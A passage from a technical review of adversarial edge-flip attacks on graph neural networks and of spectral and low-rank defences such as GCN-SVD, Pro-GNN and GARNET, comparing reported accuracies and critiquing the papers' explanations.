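| On random graphs with the most subspace energy | 80.8 | 73.3 | 70.3 | 75.1 | 65.1 | 71.6 |
| AT-GSE | 83.4 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 70.3 | 68.1 |
| AT-GSE, randomised SVD | 85.4 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 77.6 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
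| AT-GSE, Nyström | 84.7 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The last two rows use faster approximations. Randomised SVD decomposes a small random projection of the matrix. The Nyström method rebuilds the matrix from a random sample of its columns and multiplies the result by a constant. On a random graph of 1,000 nodes, an exact decomposition took 3.9 seconds per training round, while randomised SVD took 0.1 seconds and Nyström took 0.05. On PubMed, the exact version ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card, but the Nyström version fitted.

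AT-GSE was more robust than ordinary adversarial training in all four attacked columns and more accurate on clean graphs. The clean gain on CiteSeer is uncertain because the paper gives GPRGNN's accuracy without adversarial training as 74.4% in one table and 63.6% in another. The margins were smaller elsewhere, and on WikiCS at a 25% budget, ordinary adversarial training did slightly better than the Nyström version against both attacks.

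These results support the method's usefulness more strongly than they support the spectral explanation. For the fourth row of the table, Liu and colleagues used a much simpler procedure. They generated random perturbations within the budget and trained on the one with the most subspace energy. This almost matched AT-GSE against LRBCD on Cora and did better than AT-GSE against PRBCD on CiteSeer. The Nyström version, which has no specific range of singular values to raise, did best against PRBCD on both graphs. Training on random perturbations chosen without regard to energy would show whether the singular values matter, but the paper does not include that comparison. The test sets are also small, with about 270 nodes for Cora and 210 for CiteSeer, so a difference of one point is only two or three nodes.

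### Work since 2025

Newer defences still use Pro-GNN as a component. *RGDM* (2026) augments the attacked graph with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into data, and then trains either a GCN or Pro-GNN on the result. Both models were more robust to Metattack, Nettack and the topology attack when trained on the augmented graph than when trained on the attacked graph.

Other recent work applies low-rank or spectral ideas without cleaning the adjacency matrix. Wang, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Diffusion on Graph*, add synthetic nodes and edges to enlarge the training set, and penalise the classifier for using more than the low-rank part of its learned features. This kept accuracy stable when they added enough synthetic nodes to make an ordinary GCN perform worse, but the noise came from their generator, not an attacker. *LapDDPM* (2025) builds on spectral adversarial training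 by perturbing edge weights during training on graphs made from single-cell data.

*GADPN* (Deng and Liu, 2026) returns to low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix but chooses the rank automatically. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the validation accuracy at the ranks tried so far and uses that model to pick the next one. On clean graphs it chose an average of 1,950 components for Cora and 14,173 for PubMed, about 72% of the total for each, whereas Entezari and colleagues had kept 10. So choosing the rank only by validation accuracy on a clean graph favours keeping most of the weak components.

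GADPN raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 83.2%, but Deng and Liu did not test it under attack. Its design makes it unlikely to work as a defence. It deletes between 0.2% and 1% of the edges at random, uses the low-rank approximation to score unconnected pairs of nodes, and adds edges between the highest-scoring pairs to the remaining graph. The classifier therefore never receives the low-rank matrix, and on average at least 99% of an attacker's added edges would survive the random deletion.

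## What useful information do the weak components carry?

Discarding the weak components removes part of an attack, but it also removes any genuine pattern that depends on them. This is one reason GCN-SVD loses accuracy on clean graphs. A pattern survives only if its singular value is large enough, and the size of that value is a poor guide to how useful the pattern is to a classifier.

### How a small class disappears

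Suppose the two separate four-node cliques are two classes and a triangle of nodes is a third, with one edge joining the triangle to the first clique. The three largest singular values are 3.12, 3 and 2. The first two correspond mainly to the cliques and the third to the triangle, whose nodes hold 90% of the squared weight of the third singular vector.

| Pair of nodes | Original weight | Rebuilt with r = 2 | Rebuilt with r = 3 |
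| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two nodes of the triangle | 1 | 0.04 or 0.08 | 0.64 or 0.68 |
| The edge from the triangle to the clique | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| A triangle node and a clique node with no edge | 0 | 0.16 to 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.18 |

When only two components are kept, the edge that leaves the small class weighs about five times as much as any edge within that class. A GCN would then average the triangle's nodes, apart from their self-links, almost entirely with nodes of the first clique, so the small class would merge into the large one.

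Keeping as many components as there are classes works here, but it can fail when other structures produce larger singular values. If the graph also contained a hub with five neighbours that had no other edges, the hub would add two singular values of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, and the triangle's component would drop to fifth place.

A community's largest singular value depends more on how many neighbours its nodes have than on how many nodes it contains. If every node of a separate community has k neighbours, this value is k, so it is 2 for both a triangle and a ring of 1,000 nodes. Small size limits the value because a node in a group of m can have at most m − 1 neighbours there, but large, sparse regions can be just as weak. A research field in which every paper has four neighbours would rank below a single paper with 25 neighbours.

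### Low-degree nodes

The projector P onto the leading space shows what happens to individual links. Because $A_r = AP$, the rebuilt weight of a pair is

$$(A_r)_{ij} = \sum_{k \text{ neighbour of } i} P_{kj}.$$

If j is the only neighbour of i, the link between them keeps a weight of $P_{jj}$, the projection score of j, which is close to zero for most nodes. A node with many neighbours in one community keeps more of each link's weight, because the neighbours' contributions add up.

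Truncation should therefore harm low-degree nodes most, but Fang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't clearly show this. On clean graphs, GCN-SVD was less accurate than a GCN by 9.4 points on Cora, 1.4 on CiteSeer and 2.0 on PubMed. For nodes with at most five edges, the losses were 9.1, 1.8 and 1.5 points. The two groups overlap, which again weakens the comparison. A node that loses its links also keeps its own features, which may limit the loss in accuracy.

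Fang and colleagues' defence, De2GNN, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, then links low-degree nodes to others that a preliminary classifier assigns to the same class. Under Metattack with a 25% budget on Cora, it classified 74.9% of low-degree nodes correctly, compared with 71.8% without the added links and 64.1% for GCN-SVD.

### Heterophilic patterns

Even in a heterophilic graph, where most edges join nodes of different classes, the strong components can carry the useful information. For example, if all edges run between two classes and every node has the same number of neighbours, the vector that separates the classes ties for the largest singular value, so a truncated SVD can keep this pattern.

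When many classes link to each other at similar rates, no single component separates them, and the information a classifier needs may be spread over many components. Mafi and colleagues report that their rank-one approximation, which they use to study attacks on node features, is less accurate on three small heterophilic web graphs than on citation graphs. However, they give a largest eigenvalue of about 2.2 to 2.3 for the normalised matrices of the web graphs. Symmetric normalisation cannot produce an eigenvalue above 1, so the way they built the matrices may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

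### GARNET

In *GARNET*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) gave two objections to severe truncation. First, a matrix rebuilt from 50 components has a far lower rank than the clean graph, and they found that GCN-SVD's clean accuracy on Cora rose considerably as it kept more components. Second, the rebuilt matrix is dense, so training on it takes too much memory for large graphs. Their method uses the leading components only to measure distances between nodes, then builds a new sparse graph from those distances.

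The first step is a weighted spectral embedding. GARNET takes the r largest eigenvalues $\mu_k$ of the attacked graph's normalised adjacency matrix N, with unit eigenvectors $v_k$, and forms

$$V = \left[\sqrt{|\mu_1|}\,v_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|\mu_r|}\,v_r\right].$$

Row i of V gives the position of node i. If the r eigenvalues with the largest absolute values are all non-negative, $VV^\top$ is exactly the rank-r approximation of N. Deng and colleagues set r to about ten times the number of classes, or 50 on the small graphs and 500 on the large ones.

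GARNET then links each node to the k nodes with the nearest positions, with k at 30 or 50, using an approximate search that avoids comparing every pair. To justify this step, Deng and colleagues offer a proof that the squared distances between the ends of all edges add up to at most r/4. The proof leaves out the node degrees, and the bound fails for a hub with four neighbours, where the sum is 0.5 at r = 1. The bound holds if each node's position is first divided by the square root of its degree. Even then, it shows only that linked nodes tend to be close, and many unlinked nodes may be just as close.

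The third step prunes this base graph. Deng and colleagues treat the columns of V as samples from a Gaussian distribution whose inverse covariance matrix Θ is a graph Laplacian plus a multiple of the identity, and look for the graph that maximises

$$F = \log\det\Theta - \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{tr}(VV^\top\Theta).$$

Adding weight to an edge raises the first term most when the graph offers few other paths between its ends, and lowers F through the second term when the ends are far apart in V. GARNET therefore scores each edge by

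$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|U_i - U_j\|^2}{\|V_i - V_j\|^2},$$

where U is a similar embedding of the base graph, and deletes edges with low scores. The released implementation skips U and simply deletes the edges whose ends are farthest apart in V. Pruning added about two points of accuracy in the ablation, so most of the benefit came from the nearest-neighbour graph. Any existing graph network can then train on the result.

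### Why the rank stays high

GARNET's graph on Cora has a rank close to that of the clean graph. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that they have recovered clean structure, but selecting nearest neighbours can produce a high rank from very little information. For example, n points spaced evenly around a circle need only two coordinates each, yet linking every point to its two nearest neighbours gives a ring whose adjacency matrix has rank n, or n − 2 if n is divisible by four.

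The weak components of GARNET's graph are therefore new, computed from the positions in V. They can't restore a community that the leading r eigenvectors miss. But GARNET may miss fewer small communities than GCN-SVD, because it decomposes N instead of A. In N, the largest eigenvalue of every separate community is 1, no matter how small or sparse the community is. In the triangle example, the triangle's eigenvalue is 64% of the largest one in A but 84% in N.

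Deng and colleagues also compared the nodes within two steps of a target in the clean graph with those in GARNET's graph after Metattack. GARNET's graph included 94% of the clean neighbourhood on Cora and 87% on Chameleon, a heterophilic graph. About 35% of the nodes in GARNET's neighbourhoods on Cora, and about 41% on Chameleon, were not in the clean neighbourhoods. These averages cover only five randomly chosen nodes per graph.

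### Accuracy on homophilic and heterophilic graphs

The classifier in the first table is a GCN, and each cell gives its accuracy in percent before and after the attack. Nettack made five flips per target, and Metattack had a 20% budget. The Nettack rows cover only target nodes.

| Graph and attack | No defence | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | GARNET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, Nettack | 81.0 → 55.7 | 72.7 → 60.3 | 80.5 → 65.4 | 81.1 → 67.0 |
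| Cora, Metattack | 81.4 → 56.3 | 73.9 → 62.4 | 78.6 → 72.3 | 79.6 → 73.9 |
| PubMed, Nettack | 87.3 → 66.7 | 87.0 → 79.6 | 88.1 → 71.9 | 88.0 → 86.1 |
| PubMed, Metattack | 87.2 → 77.2 | 84.5 → 84.3 | 84.6 → 83.9 | 85.4 → 85.1 |

GARNET was the most accurate under every attack, although its lead over Pro-GNN on Cora was less than two points. A nearest-neighbour graph built from node features alone gave only 56.4% accuracy on Cora, so the attacked graph's leading components still held a lot of useful information.

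Deng and colleagues used GPRGNN as the classifier for Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilic graphs of linked Wikipedia pages. GNNGuard is a defence that reduces or removes the weight of suspicious edges.

| Graph and attack | No defence | Truncated SVD | Pro-GNN | GNNGuard | GARNET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon, Nettack | 71.5 → 66.3 | 62.1 → 60.4 | 58.8 → 57.1 | 64.9 → 62.2 | 72.9 → 71.8 |
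| Chameleon, Metattack | 61.4 → 53.2 | 47.3 → 45.1 | 48.4 → 46.7 | 58.0 → 49.9 | 61.1 → 60.0 |
| Squirrel, Nettack | 41.4 → 39.5 | 33.0 → 31.2 | 31.8 → 27.3 | 34.2 → 33.4 | 44.9 → 43.6 |
| Squirrel, Metattack | 39.5 → 35.2 | 31.4 → 23.9 | 31.6 → 29.4 | 37.5 → 32.7 | 43.4 → 42.0 |

All the defences except GARNET did worse than no defence. Truncation lowered accuracy so much that, on both graphs, the truncated model was less accurate before the attack than the undefended model was after it.

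The Nettack rows are a mild test, because Nettack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 5 points on Chameleon and 2 on Squirrel. It was also weak on these graphs in Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, where one flip after training made a GCN misclassify 3.1% of targets on Chameleon and 1.9% on Squirrel, while one flip by FGA succeeded on 62.4% of targets on both. Nettack did much more damage when Deng and colleagues used H2GCN, a network designed for heterophilic graphs. It cut H2GCN's accuracy on Squirrel's targets from 55.4% to 29.6%, but with GARNET the accuracy under attack was 53.3%.

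Deng and colleagues argue that GARNET suits heterophilic graphs because it reproduces the clean graph's homophily score, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. On Chameleon, the score was 0.25 for GARNET's graph and 0.23 for the clean graph. On Squirrel, the scores were 0.26 and 0.22. Both datasets have five classes. If the classes were equally large, edges placed without regard to class would give a score of about 0.20, so similar scores are weak evidence that GARNET recovered a particular pattern.

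GARNET would fail on some heterophilic patterns. In a graph with two classes of equal size, where every node links to all the nodes in the other class and none in its own, the only eigenvector that separates the classes has eigenvalue −1 in N. GARNET takes the largest eigenvalues by signed value, so it would place all the nodes at the same point.

### Scaling

GARNET's running time grows almost in proportion to graph size. Deng and colleagues tested it on OGB-Arxiv and on ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million nodes and 62 million edges, using a greedy version of the PRBCD attack. GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN ran out of memory on both. With a 50% budget, the attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 70.7% to 39.1% on OGB-Arxiv and from 75.7% to 62.7% on ogbn-products. With GARNET, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 60.9% and from 76.1% to 75.0%. The whole procedure took 40 minutes on the first graph and four hours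 on the second, about a third of the time GNNGuard took.

### Where the labels lie in learned features

A defence can also apply a low-rank penalty to features that a network has learned. *RGDM*, from November 2026, does this and measures how class labels are distributed over the resulting components. Its Robust Graph Diffusion Model first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and neighbourhood into a short row of numbers and learns to reconstruct them. A learned mask drops unreliable edges during this step. With the rows collected in a matrix Z, the training loss includes the penalty

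$$\sum_{i > r_0} \lambda_i(K), \qquad K = ZZ^\top,$$

which shrinks only the eigenvalues of K after position $r_0$. A diffusion model then learns to generate new rows for each class, and the decoder turns them into labelled synthetic nodes with edges to real ones. The final classifier trains on the attacked graph plus these nodes, so all the attacker's edges remain.

To locate the labels, the study represents each class c as a vector $y_c$ with a 1 for each member and a 0 for every other node. The share of label information in the first r eigenvectors $u_k$ of K is

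$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{(u_k^\top y_c)^2}{\|y_c\|^2},$$

where C is the number of classes. Under Metattack with a 25% budget, the first 20% of the available eigenvectors held 84.4% of this information on Cora, 80.9% on CiteSeer and 78.4% on PubMed. The remaining 16% to 22% lay elsewhere.

These figures partly overstate how well the leading directions separate the classes. A vector with the same value at every node can't distinguish classes, yet it accounts for a share of 1/C, which is 14% on Cora and 33% on PubMed. If the leading eigenvectors include something close to this vector, as they may when many of the learned features are non-negative, that share of the measured concentration is uninformative.

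The study also plots adversarial noise (the difference between the rows learned from the attacked and clean graphs) and finds it less concentrated than the labels. But the study sums lengths for the noise and squared lengths for the labels. If two directions hold 90% and 10% of the squared length, for example, the first has a 90% share by the label measure but 75% by the noise measure. So some of the gap between the curves would appear even if labels and noise were distributed identically.

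This is the spectrum of a feature matrix, not of the graph. Z combines node features with neighbourhoods, and its training penalises weak components. So the concentration of labels in K doesn't show that the leading components of A contain a similar share.

The table gives accuracy under Metattack with a 25% budget, before and after adding the synthetic nodes. SG-GSR is a recent robust graph network.

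| Graph | GCN | Pro-GNN | SG-GSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 47.5 → 61.4 | 69.7 → 72.3 | 77.8 → 79.1 |
| CiteSeer | 56.9 → 62.8 | 69.0 → 70.2 | 72.7 → 75.3 |
| PolBlogs | 49.2 → 56.5 | 63.2 → 66.9 | 87.8 → 88.8 |
| PubMed | 75.5 → 81.5 | 86.8 → 87.6 | 87.2 → 88.6 |

The synthetic nodes improved every classifier's accuracy, though the strongest one gained only 1.0 to 2.6 points. They also helped on clean graphs, so part of the benefit comes from having more labelled examples. The low-rank penalty contributed relatively little. With a GCN as the classifier, removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while removing the loss that favours sparse neighbourhoods lowered it by 3.2 to 4.7 points. Compared with having no low-rank step, replacing the penalty with a truncated adjacency matrix gave about the same accuracy on CiteSeer and PolBlogs, one point more on Cora and 0.8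 points less on PubMed.

On heterophilic graphs, again with a 25% Metattack budget, the synthetic nodes raised the accuracy of LHS, a robust network for such graphs, from 70.0% to 72.4% on Chameleon and from 35.4% to 37.9% on Actor. The study warns that a low-rank penalty can discard useful directions under heterophily, so $r_0$ is chosen by cross-validation to limit this risk. The method was not tested on these graphs without the penalty, so the gains could come entirely from its other parts.

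### When truncation is cheap and when it is costly

Deng and colleagues' experiments allow a rough estimate of how much a classifier loses without the weak components, because GARNET and truncated SVD both used 50 components on the small graphs. The table, calculated from their Metattack experiments, shows differences from the undefended model in percentage points.

| Graph | Classifier | Truncated SVD, clean | Truncated SVD, attacked | GARNET, clean |
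| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | GCN | −7.5 | +6.2 | −1.7 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | −1.4 | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| PubMed | GCN | −2.6 | +7.1 | −1.8 |
| Chameleon | GPRGNN | −14.1 | −8.1 | −0.3 |
| Chameleon | H2GCN | −6.7 | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| Squirrel | GPRGNN | −8.2 | −11.3 | +3.9 |
| Squirrel | H2GCN | −14.6 | −4.3 | −1.6 |

How much truncation harms classification depends on the classifier as well as the graph. On Cora, it harmed GPRGNN much less than a GCN, perhaps because GPRGNN can give more weight to a node's own features when the graph is less useful. Truncation also does little harm when the features are nearly sufficient for classification, as on PubMed, or when the classes form large, dense communities, as on PolBlogs.

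On Chameleon and Squirrel, truncation substantially reduced the accuracy of both classifiers. Deng and colleagues attribute this to negative weights in the rebuilt matrix, which make it harder for GPRGNN to adapt its filter. That can't be the whole explanation, because truncation generally produces negative weights on homophilic graphs too, and GPRGNN lost little accuracy on Cora.

GARNET's results are evidence against the simplest explanation for the loss from truncated SVD, that the missing components held the information the classifier needed. GARNET built its graph from 50 components without node features, yet it came within two points of the undefended model on clean Chameleon and did better than GPRGNN on clean Squirrel. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training on a dense, signed matrix, or from taking the leading components of A instead of N. This weakens Deng and colleagues'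 own argument that GCN-SVD fails because it keeps too few components.

The estimate covers only average accuracy, which can stay high even if a defence misclassifies every node in a small class. If the class contains 3% of the nodes, these errors lower average accuracy by at most three percentage points.

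## What happens when the attacker knows the weak components will be discarded?

Truncation protects a classifier only if it removes most of the attacker's changes. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for changes that survive it. Entezari and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced GCN-SVD, and Mujkanovic and colleagues later did it far more effectively.

### LowBlow

LowBlow, the attack that Entezari and colleagues designed against their own defence, starts from the perturbation E that Nettack finds for a target node. It decomposes E, replaces the components in positions i to j with the clean graph's components in the same positions, and adds the result to A. The attacked matrix is

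$$A + \sum_{k=i}^{j} \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top + E_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\sigma_k, u_k, v_k$ belong to A and $E_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of E outside the replaced positions. The positions i and j are small, for example below 100. LowBlow treats the feature matrix in the same way.

The middle term is a second copy of part of the clean graph. On its own, it would double some of A's singular values and leave its singular vectors unchanged, so it holds no information about the target or its label. Any such information must come from what remains of Nettack's changes. When Nettack flips only the target's own edges, E is a star with two nonzero singular values, so replacing positions 1 and 2 would erase all of Nettack's edge flips.

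The table gives the share of target nodes classified correctly. Truncation again keeps ten components.

| Model | Attack | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | None | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GCN | LowBlow | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GCN-SVD | Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GCN-SVD | LowBlow | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| t-PINE | LowBlow | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| t-PINE, truncated first | LowBlow | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

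The defence still helped the GCN, but its accuracy was only about half to three fifths of what it was under Nettack. Truncating the matrices before computing t-PINE's embedding made the results much worse on the two citation graphs.

LowBlow probably kept some of Nettack's changes, because the GCN got only 6% of the targets right on PolBlogs. The dataset has two classes, so a model with no useful information would get about half right. The copied components can also weaken the defence by changing which components it keeps. For example, doubling a component with a singular value of 6 raises it to 12, which ranks above a component at 10 and can push that one out of the ten that truncation retains.

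LowBlow also makes much larger changes than Nettack does. Adding a second copy of a component with a singular value of 5 has an energy of 25, about the same as 12 or 13 edge flips. Nettack's whole budget for a target with four neighbours is six flips.

Entezari and colleagues argue that a defender would notice LowBlow. It changed the degrees of the best-connected nodes, and the attacked graph failed a statistical test for having the same power-law degree distribution as the clean one. They then restricted the attack to edges that would leave the distribution unchanged. The restricted attack, like Nettack, mainly changed the small singular values. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks in general change the weak components and that truncation therefore defends against them. They gave no accuracy figures for the restricted attack.

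One restricted attack cannot establish a rule about all attacks. In the two-block graph of 200 nodes, for example, an attack can preserve every node's degree and still change a leading component more than the weak ones. Suppose an edge joins a and b in the first block, and another joins c and d in the second. The attacker deletes both and adds edges from a to c and from b to d. Every node keeps its degree, so no test based on degrees can detect the change. Thirteen such swaps take 52 flips, within the 5% budget of 55. Each flip takes about 0.01 off the eigenvalue that separates the communities, which falls from 9 to 8.48 in the matrix of edge probabilities. By Nadakuditi and Newman's formulas, the corresponding eigenvalue of the sampled graph falls from 10.22 to 9.78, while the largest eigenvalue and the boundary of the weak band do not change.

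### Choosing edges that survive truncation

Mujkanovic and colleagues kept to ordinary edge flips. Their difficulty was that a gradient attack needs to know how each possible flip would affect the classifier's output, and the SVD makes those gradients very unstable. They replaced the truncation with an approximation that is easy to differentiate:

$$(A + E)_r \approx A_r + E \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

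The attack computes $A_r$ and the projection scores once, from the clean graph. It then weights each flip by $W_{ij}$, which equals the one-sided energy share derived earlier. With r = 50 on a graph of 2,485 nodes, the average weight is 0.02, so a typical flip counts for almost nothing. The hub in the earlier example has a projection score of 0.83, so an edge from it to an ordinary node has a weight of about 0.42, and an edge to a similar hub has a weight of 0.83.

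The same weights work in other attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues added the logarithm of $W_{ij}$ to Nettack's score for each flip. They also built a greedy attack that tries every possible flip around a target and makes the most harmful one, but against GCN-SVD it skips pairs with a weight below 0.2 and tries the rest in descending order of weight.

The approximation is crude, but an attack uses it only to choose which edges to flip. For the bridge between the two cliques, it predicts an entry of 0.25, while the true entry after truncation is 0.36. The error is larger for an edge from an ordinary node to the hub. Since $A_r = AP$, the rebuilt edge's weight is roughly the hub's full projection score, 0.83, twice what the approximation predicts. Mujkanovic and colleagues always measured final accuracy on the real defence, with the SVD in place.

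They also assume that the leading eigenvectors keep roughly the same directions under attack, and report that this holds in practice. This is compatible with their remark that the SVD is highly sensitive to small changes, because individual vectors with similar singular values can rotate among themselves while the space they span barely changes, and the projection scores depend only on that space.

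The attack makes a rare failure of truncation common. Under Entezari and colleagues' degree condition, a rank-10 approximation would fail to remove Nettack's changes for only about five nodes per graph. They regarded this number as negligible, which is true if those nodes are the targets. But an attacker can instead target other nodes by changing their edges to these five hubs, and in a graph of 2,485 nodes, more than 12,000 pairs include at least one of the hubs.

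Truncation also weakens the genuine edges that would compete with the attacker's. An edge between two ordinary nodes may keep a weight of only about 0.02 if their other neighbours add little, while the new edge to the hub has a weight of 0.83. The GCN's normalisation partly offsets this advantage by dividing by the square root of the hub's large row sum.

### What the adaptive attack did to GCN-SVD

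Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven defences on CiteSeer and on a graph they call Cora ML, which has the same number of nodes (2,485) and edges (5,069) as the smaller Cora version discussed earlier. They used five random splits, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence. For each budget, the researchers ran several attacks and kept the most damaging one.

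To give each defence a fair chance, they also retuned the defences, many of which were weak with their published settings, to resist adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy. They retuned the undefended GCN in the same way. GCN-SVD kept 50 components of the adjacency matrix both before and after tuning.

On Cora ML, the attacks reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to 24% in one of the two global settings and 9% in the other. The order of the settings in the paper implies that 24% is for poisoning with a 2.5% budget (about 127 flips) and 9% is for evasion with a 5% budget (253 flips). Random guessing among seven equally large classes would give 14%. The paper's plot comparing the defences with the undefended GCN omits GCN-SVD, which did so much worse than the GCN that including it would have made the other curves unreadable.

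They also compared each defence with a classifier that ignores the graph and uses only node features. Their measure adds up a model's advantage over that classifier as the attacker's budget grows, stopping when the advantage disappears. It ranges from 0, for no advantage, to 1, for perfect accuracy throughout. GCN-SVD scored below 0.02 in one global setting, so someone expecting such an attack would do better to discard the graph than to truncate it.

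Two results suggest that GCN-SVD has little protection apart from its filter. Attacks that used the weights $W_{ij}$ were stronger than the same attacks without them. FGA, which computes only one gradient and was weak against the other six defences, also worked well against GCN-SVD.

The attacker's choice of edges fits the explanation. The edges joined nodes with far more neighbours than in attacks on the other models. They also joined nodes of the same class more often than in attacks on a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this as a sign that truncation removes some edges between classes, so the attacker has to use other edges.

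The spectral asymmetry was weaker too. With a global budget of 7.5%, attacks on GCN-SVD changed the largest singular values strongly and changed the small ones less than attacks on an undefended GCN did. So the pattern that motivated the defence depends on which model the attacker targets.

These experiments used 50 components, whereas Entezari and colleagues preferred ten and truncated the features as well. Keeping ten might remove more of the attack, but would probably still leave the attacker a way around the defence, because hubs tend to produce the largest singular values and a stricter cutoff discards their components last. In preliminary tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that GCN-SVD was not much more robust than a GCN to changes in node features, even against attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

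### Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN was harder to attack because it learns its graph during training. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a trained Pro-GNN and then retrained it on the changed graph, the attack worked only if retraining used the same random seed. They solved this by training several copies with different seeds and choosing one at random for each gradient step, so that the edge changes had to work on all of them.

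The nuclear norm also slowed training and blocked the gradients needed to attack the training process itself. The researchers dropped it from the copies used to design the attack and restored it when measuring the result. They also had to restart some attacks from random points, and to start their own poisoning attack, Meta-PGD, from edge flips it had already found against a GCN.

Dropping the nuclear norm from the copies of Pro-GNN used to design the attack did not weaken it. This casts some doubt on the low-rank explanation of Pro-GNN's robustness. If the nuclear norm penalty removed a particular kind of change, edge flips designed without it should have lost much of their effect against a defence that included it. In an ablation by Jin and colleagues, the penalty was the most useful of Pro-GNN's terms on two graphs, but they tested it against Metattack computed on a different model.

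Pro-GNN lost much of the advantage that earlier tests had reported, though it did not collapse as GCN-SVD did. Across all seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half the defences did worse than the retuned GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. Mujkanovic and colleagues name two defences that keep some real advantage, neither of which is a low-rank method. GRAND trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median.

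Edge flips designed against Pro-GNN also transferred well to other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore published their attacked graphs as a first test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, though one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. For example, GCN-SVD would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it.

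### Would a defender notice?

One could still defend truncation by arguing that attacks on the leading components are too conspicuous to matter, as Entezari and colleagues did when they discounted LowBlow.

Mujkanovic and colleagues object that LowBlow was a poor basis for the argument. It exceeds the usual limits on an attacker by producing a dense matrix of fractional weights instead of adding or deleting a few edges, yet it did less damage to GCN-SVD than their attack, which stays within those limits. They also doubt that a defender could detect an attack from a shift in the large singular values, because the defender normally sees only the attacked graph and doesn't know the original spectrum.

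Their own attack has no degree constraint, so their results don't show how much such a constraint would weaken an attack that relies on hubs, whose degrees are the easiest to notice.

Later evidence suggests that the usual tests would catch little. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined four of them in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*. Two compare degree distributions, including the test that Nettack uses. The third compares how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and the fourth compares how similar nodes are to their neighbours. For each test, Jo and colleagues ran the projected-gradient attack on Cora with four times the allowed budget, then kept the edge flips that raised the test's score least.

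This selection lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect, and against two of the tests it became slightly stronger. When the attacker selected flips this way, the scores stayed near zero until the flips amounted to between 5% and 12% of the edges, and no test gave a statistically significant result until they reached 10%. The global attacks that broke GCN-SVD needed only 2.5% and 5%.

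Jo and colleagues did not attack GCN-SVD, so their results don't prove that an attacker targeting it could pass the same tests. An attacker who must use hubs has fewer flips to choose from. But the swaps in the two-block graph show that preserving every node's degree doesn't necessarily protect the leading components, and the results on Cora show that attackers can satisfy such tests while giving up little.

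A better detector might change this. Jo and colleagues trained a graph network to score how likely it is that an attacker added each edge, and it outperformed 11 other methods in 23 of 28 comparisons. Deleting the suspicious edges also improved the accuracy of several classifiers. Attacks on GCN-SVD may be harder for such a detector to find, because they join nodes of the same class more often than attacks on a GCN do.

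### How much does the attacker need to know?

A stronger reply is that real attackers seldom know everything about the model they attack. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transfer attacks matter for security. They object only to treating resistance to them as proof that a defence is robust.

Truncation helps against an attacker who has never heard of GCN-SVD. It raised accuracy in all the tests against Nettack discussed earlier, because Nettack spends much of its budget on flips that truncation removes. But this protection depends on the attacker not suspecting truncation, and an attacker who does suspect it needs little to learn to avoid it. The weights $W_{ij}$ depend only on the graph and on r, so an attacker who can see the graph can calculate them without access to the model, and can guess r from the default of 50 in public code libraries. Mujkanovic and colleagues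 needed about three days to develop a first working attack on GCN-SVD, and anyone can now reuse their method.

It remains uncertain how much harm an attacker could do with this partial knowledge. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' experiments, the attacker also had the trained weights and the labels. To decide which of the surviving edges to add, an attacker without these would need to train a substitute classifier on whatever labels were available. A natural test would be to compute flips on an ordinary GCN with the weights $W_{ij}$ included, then apply them to GCN-SVD.

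### Models that read only the leading components

There is still much less research on attacks that use the spectrum than on spectral defences, as Mafi and colleagues noted in 2026. In a recent study, Kumar and Mishra attacked OpenGraph, a foundation model that describes each node by its entries in the leading singular vectors of the normalised adjacency matrix. OpenGraph uses these vectors to handle many different graphs, not for protection, but its attacker has to change the leading components by changing edges, as does an attacker facing a defence that discards the weak ones.

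OpenGraph was unusually fragile to direct changes in the node descriptions. A well-aimed change of 12% of a description's length removed more than half of OpenGraph's accuracy, while ordinary graph networks needed a change of 61% on average for the same loss. A simple classifier trained on the same descriptions was just as fragile, so the weakness lies in the descriptions and not in the network that processes them.

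Real edge flips are much less effective. Flipping a fifth of the edges changed the descriptions by less than 5%. Kumar and Mishra give two main reasons why so many edits have so little effect on the model.

The first is geometric. The leading space rotates most easily when the gap at the cutoff is small, and the most effective perturbation of a given size mixes the vectors on either side of that gap:

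$$E = t\,(u_k u_{k+1}^\top + u_{k+1} u_k^\top).$$

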